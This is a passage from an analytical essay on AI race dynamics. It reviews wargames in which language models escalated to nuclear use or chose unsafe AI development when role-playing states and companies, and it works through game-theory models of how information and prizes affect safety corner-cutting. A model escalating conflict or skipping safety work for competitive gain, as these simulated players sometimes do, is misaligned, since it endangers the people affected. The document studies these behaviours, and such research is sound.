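| **Players describe any move** | League and Dawson, first two versions: no war | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear use |
| **Players choose from a list** | Neither study tried this | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |

The top row suggests that a goal can cause escalation without a list, but these games don't show whether a list can do so without a goal. Whether Payne's games belong in the right-hand column is debatable. He writes that his code never spelled out the states' ultimate goals, though the aggressor's role and the territory rule came close to doing so.

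League and Dawson propose filling in the whole table by running one scenario a few hundred times with a single fixed version of one model. If the objective turns out to explain the results, they write, the earlier studies measured the games rather than the models.

#### The training text

Panda and Reddie offer a different explanation, which they call plausible. Models learn about nuclear strategy from published writing, and the classic works are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war early or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if an adversary believes the threat. Officials voice their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. Panda and Reddie admit that it is hard to know how much each of these influences affects models.

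Assuming League and Dawson used the same model in all three versions, its training text can't fully explain their result, because that text was the same each time. But it may help explain how the model pursued its objective. Red could have offered money or trade to settle the border on its terms, and a model trained on more text about such settlements might have done so. The goal may have led Red to reject a draw, and the training text may have determined what it tried next.

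Differences between models also affect the outcome. In one of Payne's scenarios, a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. The rules were the same, so they can't fully explain the difference. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training made GPT-5.2 more restrained, because developers reward models for answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to dislike aggression.

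*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes language-model simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

### Models playing AI companies

The objection to Payne's games also applies to AI race games. A player told to reach AGI first will probably hurry, and one told to maximise profit will probably neglect whatever earns no money. In Intelligence Rising, each team had its own victory conditions. If teams playing companies race under such a briefing, the result shows that players follow instructions, but not that profit makes real companies race.

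Players' behaviour can still be informative when the instructions don't explain it. Suppose a safety test costs a company 10 and removes a 20% chance of an accident that would cost it 100. The test prevents an average loss of 20, so a company that cares only about profit should run it. If teams told to maximise profit skip the test, something else must be driving them, such as a fear of coming second.

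Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play AI companies in the same race that Fernández Domingos and Han had given to human volunteers. Unsafe development is faster but puts the winner at risk of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The prize for getting furthest is 100, and companies that tie share it.

The race lasts nine rounds on average. Pham and colleagues' payoffs imply the following average results for a company that makes the same choice in every round.

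| Maximum risk of a setback | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| **60%** | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a risk of 10%, a company does better by choosing Unsafe whatever its rival does. At 60% and 90%, it does better by matching its rival's choice, which makes the game a trust dilemma. A company choosing between Safe and Unsafe at a risk of 60% should choose Safe only if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will too, but at 90% it needs to be only about 3% sure.

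A sensible player should therefore become much more cautious somewhere between 60% and 90% risk. In the mathematical model that Pham and colleagues use as a benchmark, the share of Unsafe choices falls from 98% at the lower level to about 2% at the higher one. The human volunteers behaved about the same at both levels, as did Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. The story used to present the game affected Qwen's choices more than the risk did. It never chose Unsafe at any level of risk when the story was about technology, but it did so up to about a third of the time under other stories with identical rules.

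#### One sentence about the executive

In races with three to five companies, Pham and colleagues sometimes gave the model a description of its company's executive, varying the executive's appetite for risk but keeping the payoffs and rules the same. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in about 25% of its decisions without a description, about 7% with the two most cautious executives, and about 58% with the two boldest.

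The description even reversed a pattern that had looked like a response to competition. Without it, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, as the human volunteers may also have done. When the description featured the boldest executives, it chose Unsafe more often when it was leading. A researcher who tried only one description could have drawn a confident conclusion about whether falling behind makes companies reckless, but the results under another description would have contradicted it.

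This is indirect evidence about what a company would do if told to maximise profit, because an appetite for risk is not quite a goal. The choice of model also mattered at least as much as the description. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 84% of the time with no description.

#### Whether the models understood the race

Pham and colleagues tested whether Qwen could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. A model like this can make choices that look strategic without tracking who is ahead. The full test covered only Qwen, and larger models may do much better.

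A model can match people's average behaviour without matching how individuals play. Over the first five rounds of the two-player race, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. But when Pham and colleagues sorted the players by their sequences of moves, people appeared in all eleven common patterns, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two patterns that began with both companies playing safe. A game played only by copies of one model leaves out the differences between people, which matter because a single reckless company may be enough to start a race.

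In the study by Pham and colleagues, an opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The gap between the companies was a better predictor for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk was a better one for two Gemini models. If these associations reflect what the models respond to, hiding a rival's moves could change Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour considerably and have little effect on the Gemini models. The researchers didn't test this, because they didn't hide any information. They also kept the prize at 100 in every race, so their results don't show whether a larger reward would have made the models less safe.

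### An experiment on profit and visibility

A good test of the suspicion about profit and secrecy would use one scenario, with two competing AI companies and the governments that regulate them. It would vary three things independently:

- **What the companies are told to do.** Half of the company players would be told to maximise profit. The others would read about their company and decide for themselves what it should aim for.
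- **What being first is worth.** In half of the games, the first company to release a new system would win most of the market. In the other half, both companies would sell about the same amount whoever was first.
- **What players can see.** In half of the games, companies and governments would see every company's progress and safety test results. In the other half, companies would see only their own, and governments would have to rely on what companies chose to report.

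Together these make eight conditions. Separating the instruction from the reward matters because "profit motive" could mean either. League and Dawson changed only what they told Red to do. A real chief executive may have no such instruction but still know that the company would lose most of its customers if it came second.

The researchers would decide in advance what to count, such as how often a company releases a system before finishing its safety tests and how often it misleads a government. Suppose one of these behaviors occurs in 50% of games under one condition and 70% under another. The researchers would need about 90 games per condition, or roughly 720 across all conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Running that many games is feasible with language models as players, and the researchers could repeat the experiment with models from several developers.

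Software with fixed rules should decide what happens after each move, so that no facilitator can favour the outcome he expects. Before playing, each model should pass a test like Pham and colleagues' showing that it can follow the game. The researchers should also vary the briefings' wording and language. League and Dawson cite research showing that models answer more favourably about a government when asked in the language of a country where the state controls the press. A model playing Chinese officials might therefore behave differently in Mandarin.

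People can't play 720 games, but they could play the two or three conditions in which the models differed most. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a precedent, a set of experimental wargames that varied how much the players knew. The games were for players with at least ten years of national security experience.

If both people and models released systems early when being first was worth more, without being told to care about profit, that would be good evidence that commercial reward speeds up a race. If they did so only when told to maximise profit, the instruction would be the better explanation. If the models rushed while people with the same briefing finished their tests, that would be a reason to worry about taking business advice from those models, but little evidence about companies that people run.

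## Mathematical models of what rivals know about each other

Nobody has yet run an experiment that varies what rivals in an AI race know about each other, but theorists can vary it in a mathematical model. They hold the prize, the players and the danger fixed, change only what each player knows, and work out how many precautions each would take. The players in such a model calculate perfectly and care only about what the theorist specifies, so the results describe incentives and may not match how real states or developers behave.

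In the best-known result, from *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) concluded that teams competing to build the first powerful AI take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. This challenges the view that secrecy drives the race, though later models suggest the result holds under much narrower conditions.

### How *Racing to the Precipice* works

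Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe system at 1, a rival's safe system at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe win than its own. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

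The size of μ determines how much capability matters. A team gains at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 10, one point seldom makes up for a difference in capability, but if μ is 0.1, a team that takes no precautions always beats a fully careful one.

#### When everyone knows every capability

Suppose there are two teams and A leads B by Δ. If A chooses safety *s*, B can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking A is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to B, while letting A win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. B prefers to overtake if

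*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The safest choice A can make without tempting B is *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than *e*. Going lower would only add risk, because A is already winning. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.2, A's system is safe 20% of the time and disastrous otherwise. With *e* at 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 50%. B never wins in this equilibrium, but A chooses a lower safety level when B is close behind.

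#### When nobody knows any capability

If neither team knows even its own capability, both face the same problem, so they choose the same *s* and each wins half the time. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this case was close to the truth, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

If A cuts its safety by a small amount ε, it also wins the races in which it would have trailed by less than ε, which happens with probability about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the cut gains A about ε*es*/μ. But A's system is also less safe by ε in the half of races it would have won anyway, a loss of ε/2. A stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = μ/(2*e*), capped at 1.

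#### Comparing the two

When μ and *e* are both 1, teams with no information each choose *s* = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 1/2. With public information, the leader chooses *s* = Δ. Δ is the gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1, which averages 1/3, so the average risk is 2/3. Armstrong and colleagues' general formulas give the same two figures.

The average combines two opposite effects. In a quarter of races, the lead is larger than 1/2, and publishing capabilities makes the leader more careful. For example, a leader that learns it is 0.8 ahead takes a 20% risk instead of 50%. In the other three-quarters, the teams learn that they are close, and the leader cuts its precautions to stay in front.

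#### When each team knows only its own capability

In the third case, a team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's. For two teams, Armstrong and colleagues find that each chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), up to 1. A weak team would rarely win by being careful, so it has little to lose by taking large risks. A strong team expects to win, so it takes more care to protect what it would gain. With μ and *e* at 1, the winner's average capability is 2/3 and its average safety is 1/3, so the risk is again 2/3.

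Armstrong and colleagues describe private information as safer than public information at maximum enmity, but their formulas give it a lower risk only when μ exceeds 1. At or below 1, the risk is the same for both. The results for two teams show that the order can reverse at lower enmity.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 1, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
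| **μ = 2, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 1, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **μ = 2, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams do not know even their own skill, but a regulator cannot stop a company from knowing how good its own engineers are. The practical choice is therefore between the last two columns, private and public information, and in the model, neither is always safer. When skill matters a lot, private information is safer, because a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Under public information, two strong teams can also be dangerous if their skill levels are close.

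More teams usually raise the risk. With five teams and μ and *e* at 1, the risk is 80% without information and 83% in the other two cases. The exception is when information is private and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because it is unlikely that all five are weak.

### When the better team doesn't always win

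In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. That makes the last sliver of safety extremely expensive for two teams that know they are level. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the rest of the model for two states but let luck play a part. If a state's score exceeds its rival's by *k*, its chance of winning is

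1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. A state with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1 and 73% of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works and high when the technology is a new version of an existing one.

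When two equally capable states are nearly tied, a state that cuts safety by ε raises its chance of winning by *m*ε/4. Winning is worth *es* to it, but the cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, as before. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = 2/(*me*), capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, level rivals take full precautions if *m* is 2, but choose a safety level of 37% if *m* is 6 and 11% if it is 20. In the 2013 model, they would take no precautions.

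If one state has a lead of 0.8, with *m* still at 6 and enmity at 0.9, solving the model gives a safety level of about 86% for the leader and about 29% for the laggard. The leader wins four times in five, and the overall risk of disaster is about 25%, compared with 63% for the level rivals. In both cases, the rivals know exactly how large the gap between them is. More information can therefore reduce the risk if it reveals a wide gap or increase it if it reveals a narrow one, so officials need to know which is more likely.

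For μ of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is, averaged over all possible gaps, safer than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. In an uncertain race, states that learn they are close still have little to gain by cutting corners, so learning this does less harm. Weak states that know only their own capability respond less to the larger role of luck and keep taking risks. Never knowing one's own capability is still at least as safe as knowing it privately.

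Emery-Xu and colleagues' advice on disclosure depends on how far AI has come. In 2023, they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, and warned that hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk. States that believe a little more effort will decide the race cut corners, even if they are wrong. By September 2026, leaders of several American AI companies were calling for a slower pace, which suggests that they no longer saw themselves at an early stage. If they are right, publishing who is ahead is more dangerous than it was in 2023.

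#### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about how many missiles his factories were producing, and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union could have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built missiles quickly because it believed it was far behind and could not check. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, and it discovered that year that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

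They treat the missile gap as a race with private information and one side far ahead, in which disclosure would have helped. But by 1961 the United States was ahead, so the case may show more about the effects of falsely believing you are behind than about how a country that is actually behind behaves. Under either interpretation, better information would have helped if the Americans had believed it.

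The satellite race is their example of the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch proved to the United States that its rival was slightly ahead, and it launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking rivals to build their own.

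Four hand-picked cases, one of which is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, can't test a theory, and the satellite race was mostly expensive rather than dangerous. The atomic bomb better illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As the uncertainty shrank, American spending rose, and the government went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the war also grew fiercer in those years, so rising enmity could explain much of this behaviour.

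### Sharing knowledge to keep a rival out of the race

Sharing technology with a rival is different from telling it how far ahead you are. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard stops competing for the most powerful kind. They took the idea from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which nuclear-armed states help others with civilian nuclear power in return for a promise not to build weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some of that help and checks that the recipients keep their promise.

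Their model has two states and many rounds. In each round:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, and may also cause a failure that harms both states.
3. Any discovery may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. The first state to reach it gets a lasting benefit, the other suffers a lasting loss, and the race ends.
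4. The state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it one older discovery each time the leader makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The leader is guaranteed to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without having to develop it. Both avoid the failures that the laggard's own research would have caused.

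#### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

Both sides have to prefer the deal to a race, and whether they do can depend on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind refuses the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. When the gap is two discoveries, both sides accept. When it is three or more, the leader refuses because it no longer fears losing and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

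Depending on the gap between them, both sides can choose to cooperate when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching. If those advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out with or without a deal. If they are worth too much, the two sides won't both cooperate, whatever the gap.

A larger penalty for losing the race can make the deal possible. In the example above, the penalty is 4 per round. When Stafford and Trager lower it to 1, the laggard is willing to give up at any gap, but the leader never shares, because losing the race would do it little harm. Other models directly address how the size of the reward affects whether companies race in the first place.

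Paying a laggard to stay out of the race often fails in cases where sharing knowledge with it would work. The leader's gap grows with every discovery until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this, so it races while it still has a chance. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that cheats. Cash works in other cases, including some where sharing doesn't. Letting a rival use a finished AI model without learning how it works would presumably be more like paying cash.

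This is also a reason to be careful about the complete openness that *AI 2040* proposes. In Stafford and Trager's example, a leader that let its rival come within one discovery would give the rival a reason to leave the deal.

#### Cheating and the nuclear precedent

The bargain can survive some secrecy. In one extension, the laggard can research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries, but it chooses not to if transformative AI is probably far off, or if failures are likely or damaging. In another, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader shares on a fixed schedule. That deal can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

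The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is encouraging but disputed. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager argue that states close to a bomb would not have accepted the treaty without help with civilian nuclear technology, and the final text guaranteed that help after those states objected to the first draft. But they also cite studies that found countries receiving such help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

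AI may be a harder case than nuclear technology because last year's methods for training AI models are usually the starting point for this year's. A nuclear treaty can at least try to separate power stations from bombs. States in the model don't choose how careful to be, so the bargain reduces risk only because fewer of them do dangerous research. Stafford and Trager expect that it would also relieve the pressure to cut corners on safety.

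### Finding out that a rival has broken its word

In the 2013 model, each team makes only one choice before the race ends, so it cannot respond to what a rival does. It can use information only to judge how hard it must compete. Stafford and Trager point out that when a race lasts many rounds, each side can also use information to punish the other for breaking an agreement, which can make the agreement worth keeping.

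*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing AI companies. AI safety improves at a steady rate, and if the more capable company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid this risk by "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety does. Each company paces as long as the other has always done so, and races if it discovers that the other has not.

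Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival learns that a company is racing only after a delay. The effect can be calculated using the profit, discount and safety-speed values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an added constant disaster rate of 0.75 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. For each unit of current profit, pacing is worth 0.40. Racing is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once and races too, but 0.44 if the rival never notices. Breaking an agreement to pace is therefore worth more than keeping it if the delay is long enough.

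Transparency matters only when the danger is in this middle range. Below it, a company would race even if its rival noticed immediately, and above it, pacing is an equilibrium however long the rival takes to notice.

Even with perfect visibility, both companies racing is also an equilibrium if there is any delay between building and releasing a model, because a company that expects its rival to race will race too. Companies still have to promise to slow down, and seeing inside a rival's laboratory quickly makes it possible to keep that promise.

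### Capability, safety methods and danger

In these models, the effect of openness depends heavily on what the information is about, a distinction that debates about openness in AI often overlook. The 2013 result concerns information about capability, meaning who is ahead and by how much. Slightly changing the model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows why the result doesn't carry over to two other kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues did not make the changes below, but their equations are simple enough to adapt.

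**Safety methods.** Suppose somebody publishes a technique that halves the speed a team must give up for any level of safety. In the first example, where nobody knows any capability and μ and *e* are 1, each team gave up half a point of speed for 50% safety. The same half point now gives it total safety, so the risk falls from 50% to zero. If capabilities are public, the risk falls from 67% to 42%. Publishing a safety method therefore reduces the risk in both cases, although publishing capabilities does not. (Halving the speed given up for safety is equivalent to doubling μ, so these figures are also in the second row of the table.)

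This assumes that both teams can use the technique and that they learn nothing else from it. Some teams in Intelligence Rising kept safety research secret because it might have revealed how their systems worked. A technique that also makes models more capable could change who is ahead.

In the 2013 model, everyone knows that a system built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose the teams wrongly believe the chance is only two-thirds, and that precautions reduce it in proportion. With μ and *e* at 1 and no information about capabilities, they take no precautions, and disaster is certain. Convincing them of the true danger raises their safety level to 50% and halves the risk. If they also learn who is ahead, the average risk is 67%, lower than if they stayed mistaken but higher than with the warning alone.

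Accurate news about danger can also increase the risk. If the true chance of disaster is two-thirds but the teams believe it is certain, they choose a safety level of 50% and the actual risk is 33%. Correcting their mistake leads them to drop their precautions, which doubles the risk to 67%. So publishing evidence of danger helps when developers are too relaxed but can increase the risk when they are too worried.

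One document often contains all three kinds of information. A report that a model can find security flaws on its own is evidence of danger, but competitors can also learn from it how capable the model is. An independent auditor could publish the danger and the precautions that worked while keeping detailed comparisons between companies private. How well this would work depends on how much competitors could infer from what was published.

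Stafford and Trager also distinguish knowing who is ahead from knowing what it takes to win. They argue that the second kind of knowledge causes the harm from information in the 2013 model, because a team knows exactly how much safety to give up to beat its rival. When nobody knows the steps to transformative AI, a rival's position is a less useful guide to how much safety to give up. This argument is close to Emery-Xu and colleagues' point about decisiveness, and it weakens as the steps become clearer.

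### The assumptions that matter most

#### Only the winner can cause a disaster

In the basic versions of both static models, a team that loses the race does no damage. Emery-Xu and colleagues also modelled a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk, since a failed test can be as dangerous as a successful one. With μ and enmity at 1, no information and no luck, the risk rises from 50% to 75% if the winner and the loser contribute equally to safety. Each state's precautions slow only that state, but it gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer. The loser is also likely to be the weaker state, which has more reason to neglect safety.

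This probably makes the basic models too optimistic about AI, because several companies can release powerful systems within months of each other. It does not by itself reverse the ranking of public and private information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, risk rose under all three kinds of information as the loser's share grew.

#### Safety always costs the same amount of speed

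In these models, a team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety, however many precautions it has already taken. Real precautions vary in how much they slow a team down. Some tests take an afternoon and catch obvious faults, while establishing that a system has no hidden goals might take years or prove impossible. If the first precautions are quick, even close rivals may take them. Some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so it may not slow a team down at all.

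Safety works differently in recent models. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country either joins a moratorium or races, and a system built by racing has a fixed safety level of 85%. A frontrunner that is barely ahead therefore takes the same risk as one that is far ahead, which removes the mechanism behind the 2013 result. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), safety comes from learning over time, at a fixed rate that is the same for both players. A player who waits gets a safer system but may lose the race. The paper acknowledges the fixed rate as a limitation and sketches an extension in which each player can pay to learn faster.

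Rivals may also choose when to use a technology they already have. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up with the leader. It puts less pressure on the leader than the laggard in *Racing to the Precipice*, which can always threaten to overtake by dropping precautions.

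#### Everyone knows the risk and minds it equally

A team that chooses *s* = 0.5 in the 2013 model knows that its system has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. No AI company could give such a figure with confidence. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about whether safety research works would make a cautious state invest less in it, because the research would certainly slow the state down but might not reduce the risk. Uncertainty about the danger itself could have the opposite effect if companies prepare for the worst.

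Rivals may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind disasters less than democracies do. If so, a democracy takes fewer precautions when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy, because it expects its rival to be less careful. The claim about autocracies may not hold for AI, but the same mechanism applies if the careless rival is a company.

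#### Nobody chooses what to reveal

The static models assume from the start that capabilities are either public or not, whereas real governments and companies affect what their rivals know by boasting, keeping quiet and spying. Emery-Xu and colleagues list voluntary disclosure and espionage among their model's omissions, and cite an estimate that spying gave the Soviet Union the atomic bomb a year or two earlier.

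Letting companies choose whether to reveal their leads could undo some of the benefit of secrecy. A company with a large lead gains by proving it, since a rival that knows it is far behind has less reason to cut corners. A company with a narrow lead would rather say nothing. Once rivals understand this, they will take silence as a sign that the race is close and act as if the narrow lead were public. An inspector who published only reassuring results would face the same problem.

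This reasoning holds only if companies can prove their claims. If they can't, those with a narrow lead will claim a wide one, much as Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength. Rivals will then either believe them and panic or learn to ignore every company's claims.

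## Mathematical models of the reward for winning: company profit and the US–China dilemma

Models that vary what rivals know about each other mostly keep the prize for winning fixed. Other models keep that knowledge fixed and vary the prize, the length of the race or the harm from an accident, to find out when careful work stops being worthwhile. Some of these models describe companies and others describe states, but the two are connected because a company's earnings can change what its government wants.

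### A race for income and a final prize

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model companies competing for supremacy in some field of AI, which takes *W* rounds of safe work to reach. A company works either safely or unsafely, under these rules:

- The market pays 4 per round, which two companies share in proportion to their speed.
- Precautions cost a safe company 1 per round.
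- An unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast, so it finishes a 100-round race in about 67 rounds.
- In each round, an unsafe company may be found out. If so, it earns nothing that round, and a rival that has not been found out takes the whole market.
- The first company to finish wins a prize *P*, and companies that tie share it.
- A company that always works unsafely has a probability *r* of an accident that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize.

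Suppose the chance of being found out is 50% per round and *r* is 40%. The payoffs per round are then as follows.

| Company's work and rival's work | Formula | *W* = 100,000, *P* = 10,000 | *W* = 100, *P* = 10,000 | *W* = 100,000, *P* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both safe** | *P*/2*W* + 1 | 1.05 | 51 | 6 |
| **Safe against unsafe** | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **Unsafe against safe** | (1 − *r*)(1.5*P*/*W* + 1.2) | 0.81 | 90.7 | 9.7 |
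| **Both unsafe** | (1 − *r*)(0.75*P*/*W* + 1.5) | 0.95 | 45.9 | 5.4 |

In the long race with the small prize, safe work pays better whatever the rival does, because most of the money comes from the market and an unsafe company loses its share whenever it is found out. Cutting the race to 100 rounds makes unsafe work pay better whatever the rival does, because the prize is then worth far more than the market. This shorter race is a prisoner's dilemma, since both companies would be better off if both were safe (51) than if both were unsafe (45.9).

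Raising the prize a hundredfold has the same effect as making the race a hundred times shorter, because the formulas depend only on the ratio of the prize to the length of the race, *P*/*W*. A company that starts to believe supremacy is two years away instead of twenty should therefore behave as if the prize had grown tenfold.

Han and colleagues also include companies that start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. This retaliation often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but in a short race it comes too late, because the unsafe rival's one-round head start is enough to win the whole prize.

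#### When regulation helps or harms

In a short race with these speeds, Han and colleagues find that regulation is needed only when the risk of an accident is between about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, companies learn to be safe without it. Below 33%, they work unsafely and earn more per round than they would if all were safe, so forcing them to be careful would reduce their welfare. With more than two companies, the range that needs regulation widens, because it becomes more likely that an unsafe company wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and others that fragmenting an industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

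In a very long race, companies can be too careful. Suppose the race lasts a million rounds and the risk of an accident is 20%. Two unsafe companies would earn about 1.2 each per round, and two safe ones about 1.0. But each company does better by being safe, partly because it takes the whole market whenever an unsafe rival is caught. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking here, for instance by monitoring less.

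I would not rely on this advice for AGI because the model defines welfare as the average payoff to the developers. Han and colleagues show that the short-race results still hold when an accident also hurts the other competitors, but the model leaves out people outside the race.

The other reason is that payoffs are averaged per round. In the 100-round race with a 20% risk, two unsafe companies earn 61 each per round and two safe ones earn 51. Over the whole race, however, each unsafe company expects about 4,080 and each safe one 5,100. Unsafe work has the higher average only because it finishes a third sooner. Averaging per round makes sense for a company that can start an equally profitable project the next day, but less sense for the last race a company expects to run.

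A regulator would also have to know the accident risk to choose the right policy. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later summary of this research, notes that data on this risk are usually scarce early in a technology's development. It also warns that punishing all unsafe work can hold back beneficial innovation in a short race.

#### Companies that imitate instead of planning

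Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 companies. Now and then, one company compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's behaviour. In their main examples, the chance of copying is about 73% if the other company earns 10 more per round. An obvious objection to the model is that no company thinks ahead about what its rival will do next or proposes an agreement.

This matters most when the risk is around 70%. In the 100-round race, a company facing a safe rival now earns 51 by being safe and 45 by being unsafe, so two companies that trusted each other would both stay safe. But against an unsafe rival, a safe company earns 1.8 and an unsafe one 23. If companies only imitate each other, a population in which all are unsafe rarely becomes safe, because the first company to switch earns so little that no others copy it. Two chief executives could instead agree to switch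 together, provided each was about 79% sure that the other would do so. The model therefore probably underestimates how well a few companies with lawyers and a shared regulator can coordinate.

On the other hand, companies do copy competitors, and the volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The learning process is harder to defend, because imitators learn what works by watching many races end, some in accidents, and no company will have watched many races to AGI.

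The model also assumes that customers pay nothing extra for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) drops this assumption. Businesses that build products on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so the developer can charge them more for a safer one, and competition among those businesses generally raises investment in safety. In Han and colleagues' long race with the small prize, such a premium would strengthen an existing preference for careful work. In the 100-round example with a 40% risk, the premium would have to be about 40 per round to make careful work the better choice, ten times what the entire market pays. Customers' willingness to pay for safety can therefore influence companies that earn mostly from customers, but probably not companies that are mainly after the final prize.

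### When two countries are trapped

Abraham and colleagues analyse two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace of development. AGI is worth *A* to the country that develops it first and *B* to the other. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the harm from catastrophes that acceleration makes more likely.

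Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. If it is less, they can also both keep to the baseline pace if each expects the other to.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%, so that accelerating alone gains a country 0.25 × 80, or 20, before counting the danger. Its payoffs are then:

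| | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| ***c* = 15: baseline** | 60 | 25 |
| ***c* = 15: accelerate** | 65 | 45 |
| ***c* = 25: baseline** | 60 | 15 |
| ***c* = 25: accelerate** | 55 | 35 |

When *c* is 25, a country should stay at baseline only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will.

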